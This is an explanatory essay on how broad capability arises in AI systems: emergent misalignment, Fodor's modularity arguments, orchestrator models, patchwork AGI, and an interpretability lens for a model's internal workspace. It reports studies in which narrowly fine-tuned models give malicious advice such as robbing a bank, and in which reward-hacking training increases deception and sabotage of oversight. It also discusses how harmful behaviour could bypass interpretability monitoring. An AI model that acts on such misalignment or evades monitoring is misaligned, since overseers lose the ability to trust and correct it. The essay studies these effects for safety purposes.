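Language models are the best-known case, and their breadth comes from what their training texts are about. In the main stage of training, they have a single task, which is to predict the next token of a text. The error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The texts include Spanish letters, legal contracts and worked sums. A network that reliably predicts "49" after "(4 + 17) × 2 + 7 =" has to do the arithmetic, unless it has memorised the answer. If the texts were all records of chess games, the same task would produce a network that predicts chess moves.

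A specialist fine-tuned from a general model starts with that model's abilities, and training on a few thousand examples about tax law won't remove most of them. The training can also change the model's behaviour far outside tax law. Researchers have studied this effect mainly in a harmful form called *emergent misalignment*.

### Bad car advice and bank robbery

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

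In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced this and extended it to eight fields of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and fine-tuned separate copies of the model on each kind of answer. They then gave the copies 44 unrelated prompts and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

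One prompt asked for ten ways to make money quickly. The original GPT-4o suggested freelance work, while a copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. The next table shows how this effect depended on the training.

| Training | Effect on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice in one field | Broad misalignment |
| Correct advice in the same field | None |
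| Reinforcement learning that rewards wrong answers | Broad misalignment |
| Reinforcement learning in which the model cheats on real coding tasks | No broad misalignment, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |
| Ordinary data written by people | Misalignment only if the new model was slightly incoherent or the original slightly misaligned |
| Insecure code, then 200 harmless examples | None left |

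To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the harmful training and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. Ten features strongly controlled the malicious answers. Strengthening the most powerful one, which they called a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned copies.

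Wang and colleagues suggest that the training activates something the model had already learned. Their reinforcement learning experiments support this, because scores alone were enough to produce the broad effect, even though a score for an answer carries much less information than a written example.

The size of the effect varies greatly between experiments. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six small models, made by training two general models on three kinds of bad advice. Only one showed significant emergent misalignment, in 18% of its answers (± 8 points). The training also included ordinary conversations, which apparently suppressed the effect in the others. The rates also depend on the questions and the scoring. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), for instance, uses 56 open-ended questions and counts an answer as misaligned if GPT-4o gives it an alignment score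 below 30.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces the effect but describes it as brittle. A few good examples at first seemed to realign the misaligned models almost immediately, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the researchers removed that difference, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment varies across questions, and that a model's activations before the narrow training partly predict which answers will go wrong. They also tried different learning schedules, looking for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

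These experiments show that a narrow change in training can have broad effects on behaviour. They don't show that narrow training creates broad competence, because GPT-4o had already learned what a Ponzi scheme was. A network trained from scratch only on car advice would have no such knowledge to misuse. When someone builds specialists from a general model, a component's assigned task therefore doesn't limit how it behaves outside that task. A car-advice component could pass every test on cars, or fail a few, and the results wouldn't show how it answers questions about money.

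### Fodor's reasons for doubting that modules can think

Builders could avoid this inherited breadth by training every component from scratch on its own task. But the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave two reasons to doubt that narrow parts could together produce general thought. He was writing about the human mind, which he believed consists partly of narrow parts he called *modules*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists nine features that Fodor used to describe modules in 1983, such as speed and a restricted subject. The most important here is *informational encapsulation*, which means that a module can't use information held elsewhere in the mind. For example, in a well-known visual illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*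 explains that Fodor thought the senses and language were encapsulated, but not the central systems that form beliefs and make decisions.

Fodor's first reason is that anything a person knows may turn out to be relevant to a new question. He compared this with science, where a fact about plants could bear on a problem in astronomy if somebody saw the connection. Suppose a shopkeeper's sales fell in March because of a new bus timetable. A module with access only to sales figures could not identify the cause. Adding bus timetables to its data would solve this case, but next time the cause might be a school holiday or a rumour about the shop.

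People also judge an explanation by how well it fits everything else they believe. If money is missing from the till, theft may be the simplest explanation to someone who believes the new cash register works, but far-fetched to someone who knows it miscounts. People can't make such judgements from any fixed subset of their beliefs. Fodor concluded that the more widely a mental process draws on what a person knows, the less anybody understands it.

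His second reason, from *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), is that whatever sends each problem to the right module must be less specialised than any one module. If one module handles the inputs in a set A₁ and another handles those in a set A₂, whatever chooses between them has to accept every input in A₁ ∪ A₂. Giving each module its own gatekeeper doesn't help, because something then has to select the inputs for each gatekeeper.

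Fodor accepted that this regress could end at the senses if a simple physical cue were enough to activate the right module. But some psychologists had proposed a module for detecting cheats in social exchanges, and no colour or shape marks a situation as a social exchange. Recognising one seems to require the kind of general thinking that the modules were supposed to replace.

The argument proves that the chooser must accept a wide range of inputs, but not that it must be good at a wide range of tasks. A postal worker can sort letters for a hundred specialists without being able to answer any of the letters. How much competence the chooser needs depends on whether each input is labeled with the specialist it should go to or the chooser has to work that out from the content.

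A system with excellent specialists can still perform badly if its router often picks the wrong one. Suppose each specialist succeeds 99% of the time on its own task and never on anything else. If the router picks the right specialist 80% of the time, each step succeeds about 79% of the time (0.8 × 0.99), and a job that requires ten such steps succeeds about 10% of the time. If the router is right 99% of the time, the same specialists complete about 82% of the jobs.

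### How defenders of massive modularity reply

*Massive modularity* is the view that reasoning and decision-making also consist of modules. Many of its supporters are evolutionary psychologists, who argue that a mechanism with no built-in assumptions would have too many possibilities to consider. Their view changes what counts as a module. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), define modules by their specialised functions and do not require encapsulation. Similarly, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Modularity* says that a module, in the field's typical sense, is a component that is in some suitable way distinct and specialised.

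Under this definition, a module can have access to all the information in a system and still process only the kind it can use. Barrett compared modules to enzymes, which share a cell with thousands of kinds of molecule and react only with those of the right shape. A cell doesn't need a dispatcher to send each molecule to the right enzyme, and modules could likewise draw on a common pool of information without one.

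FlexOlmo's separately trained experts work a little like this, since each handles the tokens whose vectors best match its own. But the token vectors come from the shared layers of a general model, which learned from a broad range of public text. The matching can be simple because those layers have already done much of the sorting. The experts' scores also have to be comparable, or an expert whose scores are too high would receive tokens it handles badly.

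Peter Carruthers, a philosopher who defends massive modularity, answers the shopkeeper problem differently. He points out that people use quick rules to search only a small part of memory, and stop when they find something good enough. The part they search varies from one occasion to the next, so no fact is permanently out of reach. This describes real shopkeepers well, including those who never think of the bus timetable. It is less clear how quick rules would find the right part of memory for a new kind of problem.

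Both sides were arguing about brains, but a machine doesn't have to be built like a brain. Builders of current agent systems usually solve both of Fodor's problems by giving them to a general language model acting as the orchestrator.

### How small an orchestrator can be

The orchestrator can be smaller than other models in the system. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) describes one with 8 billion weights that calls other models and various tools. Its training rewarded correct results, low cost and respect for users' preferences about which tools to use. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, the system scored 37.1%, compared with 35.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5, and was 2.5 times as efficient.

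*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) trains a language model to direct much larger ones. For each question, the Conductor divides up the work, writes instructions in plain language, and decides how the other models communicate. The combined system outperformed each of the larger models working alone. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains only the orchestrator, so any improvement during training has to come from better coordination.

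These orchestrators are small but not narrow. *COLLATOR* (2026) starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general assistant with 7 billion weights, and trains it to assign work to models with 7, 14 or 32 billion. The training used at most 480 examples from each dataset. So few examples could teach the model to coordinate, but it must have learned to understand language and the subjects of the questions earlier.

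The experiments partly support the postal comparison, because they show that an orchestrator can direct models that are better than it is at the tasks. But they don't establish how narrow an orchestrator can be, because the ones tested could already read ordinary language on almost any subject. One way to find out would be to train an orchestrator from scratch only on records of tasks and plans, then test it on new kinds of requests.

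### General capability from a network of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) revive the idea behind Drexler's collection of services. They argue that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a *patchwork* of agents, none of which is generally intelligent on its own. They define general intelligence as the ability to perform any task that people routinely perform.

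Their example is a financial report that none of the four agents involved could have written alone. One agent plans the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. The planner then combines the results.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for patchwork intelligence by checking whether a group routinely solves problems that none of its members can solve, across enough subjects. In symbols, let Cᵢ be the set of tasks that agent i can do alone, and C the set that the group can do. The tasks that exist only through combination are

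C \ (C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ),

which means everything in C that isn't in any of the other sets. For a thousand networks that each do their own task behind a router, this set is empty, since all the breadth comes from the components and from choosing correctly among them. For the financial team, it contains at least the report.

The result depends on what counts as "alone". If the planner is a general language model with access to the search tool, the document reader and code execution, it may well write the report without the other agents. In that case, the tools expanded what the planner could do, and the other agents added nothing it lacked. Measuring generality raises the same difficulty, because a model's score can depend heavily on its harness.

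The best argument for the patchwork is economic. A top model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates demand for many specialized models and for software that directs work to them. Standard protocols then let agents find and use one another's skills. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may contribute as much to general capability as the skills themselves. General capability could emerge gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better orchestrator. It could also emerge without an orchestrator if agents bought skills from each other, and people might not notice at first.

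Part of the case for using a team of models has weakened since December 2025, when Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not handle software tasks that take a person three hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, and gives a figure of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Fewer tasks need a team when a single model can work unaided for longer, but this does not affect the argument from cost.

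### Why a single agent might do better

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made the case for integrated agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that an AI that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it, so it loses to one that acts for itself wherever speed matters. He also argued that choosing actions makes a system better at thinking, because an agent can decide which data to collect, which calculation to continue and when to stop, and can learn from the results. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo was also sceptical of many of Drexler's conclusions.

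Integration also helps when decisions depend on each other. Suppose one service decides whether a shop advertises and another decides how much stock it orders. The table gives the weekly profit in thousands of euros.

| | Little stock | Much stock |
|---|---|---|
| **No advertising** | 4 | 0 |
| **Advertising** | −2 | 10 |

If the shop starts with little stock and no advertising, neither service can raise the profit by changing its own decision. Advertising alone leads to empty shelves and angry customers, and extra stock alone goes to waste, so the profit stays at 4. A planner that considers both decisions together finds that changing both raises the profit to 10.

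A collection of services can also find it if an orchestrator considers both decisions together. But nobody can list in advance which decisions will turn out to depend on each other, which is the shopkeeper problem again. The orchestrator therefore needs a view of the whole business, and it becomes the part of the system with general competence. A single planner can't check every combination either, since thirty yes-or-no decisions have about a billion combinations. It has to treat some decisions separately, and Simon's near-decomposable systems are those in which doing so makes the result only slightly worse.

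An agent that can call every specialised service has all the capabilities of the collection, provided it coordinates them equally well, and a collection that includes the agent as a service has all the agent's capabilities. Neither is therefore inherently more capable, and the choice between them depends on cost, speed and how much the tasks interact. In tests by Kim and colleagues, an orchestrated team beat a single agent at financial research, which divides easily, but lost to it at a planning game whose steps depend on each other.

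The systems people build have a general model at the centre and cheaper or more specialised components around it. As Drexler predicted, services work together in these systems, but much of the breadth comes from the general model, which his proposal was meant to make unnecessary. Tracing what such a system does therefore depends partly on being able to follow what happens inside that model.

### A shared workspace inside one network

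In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a language model contains something like the workspace described by *global workspace theory*. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processors that mostly work separately, and a small amount of information at a time becomes available to all of them. This sharing would allow a mind with Fodor's modules to think flexibly.

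A shared format also reduces the number of translations a network needs. If 100 parts produce results and 100 others use them, connecting every pair separately would require 10,000 translations. With a shared format, each part has to learn only one translation, to or from that format, for a total of 200. Standard protocols between agents have the same advantage.

To look for such a format, Gurnee and colleagues developed the *Jacobian lens*. For every token, a language model keeps a running vector h, which each layer reads and updates. The researchers measured how a tiny change in h at a given layer affects the network's final vectors, at that token and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts to get a table J for each layer, and then computed

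lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J h)).

Here norm rescales the vector, W is the table the model uses to turn its final vector into word scores, and softmax turns those scores into shares that add up to 1. The words with the largest shares are those that h makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Because of the averaging, the lens picks out words that h generally makes more likely, even if the model never produces them in this text.

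For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers exchanged the part of h that stood for "spider" with the part for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, random exchanges produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

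Many operations can use the same vector. When the researchers replaced the vector for "France" with the one for "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, this worked in 76 of 192 attempts, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

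Gurnee and colleagues call the active part of this format the *J-space*. It typically has about 25 active word vectors, several of which may belong to one idea, and accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations. It influences reasoning much more than its size would suggest. In one experiment, they split the representation of an unspoken step, such as "spider", into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the small part inside changed the answer on 61% of prompts, while swapping the larger remainder changed it on 28%. When they kept the remainder from affecting the J-space, the 28% fell to 6%.

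Much of the model's work doesn't depend on the J-space. After reading a Spanish passage, the model had "Spanish" in its J-space. When the researchers replaced it with "French", the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Suppressing the ten most active vectors at each token nearly eliminated two-step reasoning, but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions or judging whether a text was positive. Performance on school mathematics fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

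The workspace is present before a model is trained as an assistant, so next-word prediction alone can produce it. But Gurnee and colleagues did not find the separate specialised modules around it that the theory describes in the brain. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), the neuroscientists who developed much of that theory, call the finding a landmark in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, but point out several differences from the brain, such as the lack of a dedicated group of neurons. The result is therefore evidence that flexible competence benefits from a shared format, but not that general competence can be assembled from narrow parts.

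### Whether the workspace makes a general network easier to trace

Before this research, a single large network seemed to lack the readable interfaces that make a pipeline traceable. The J-space partly substitutes for them. An engineer can read a short list of words in the middle of a calculation, change one and see whether the answer changes, much as Nushi and colleagues did with the captioner's word list. This can help locate a fault inside one network. For example, if the model answers that an ant has eight legs, and "spider" appears in the middle layers, replacing it with "ant" would test whether the mistake happened in identifying the animal or in recalling how many legs it has.

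The lens can also reveal things that even a complete log of messages would miss. In a test with invented search results about Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 ignored the results without explaining why, but at that point in the text the lens showed words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud".

Information is harder to trace to its source than in a pipeline. The lens shows that "spider" is present but not which part of the network put it there, and Gurnee and colleagues haven't yet explained how information gets into the J-space. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, writes in his commentary that the lens finds the variables a model is using but reveals little about how the model computes them, so it doesn't explain the mechanism. He expects it to be good for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, with many false alarms. His team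 reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another company, so they are unlikely to be specific to Anthropic's models.

The J-space also doesn't bound a network's behaviour. Everything that passed from the captioner's detector to its language model was on the word list, but nothing forces a general network's decisions through the J-space in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become automatic through practice and bypass the J-space, as the Spanish continuation did. The lens also shows only single tokens, so it can miss a plan that has no one-word name. For these reasons, they don't think reading the J-space is enough to monitor a model.

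Further training could make the words less reliable. Nanda notes that if developers train models heavily to reason in vectors instead of text, the models' internal representations may drift away from human language. The translators that came to use "punk" for "child" drifted in a similar way, but anyone could read their messages.

It is therefore still easier to trace what passes between the components of a system with readable interfaces than to trace what happens inside a general network. But when the components are themselves general language models, an engineer needs records of both. The messages show which agent the orchestrator called and what it asked for, and the lens might show what the orchestrator had identified as the problem when it chose that agent. Gurnee and colleagues studied models one at a time, so it remains to be tested whether the words in an orchestrator's J-space would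 help find the cause of a team's failure.
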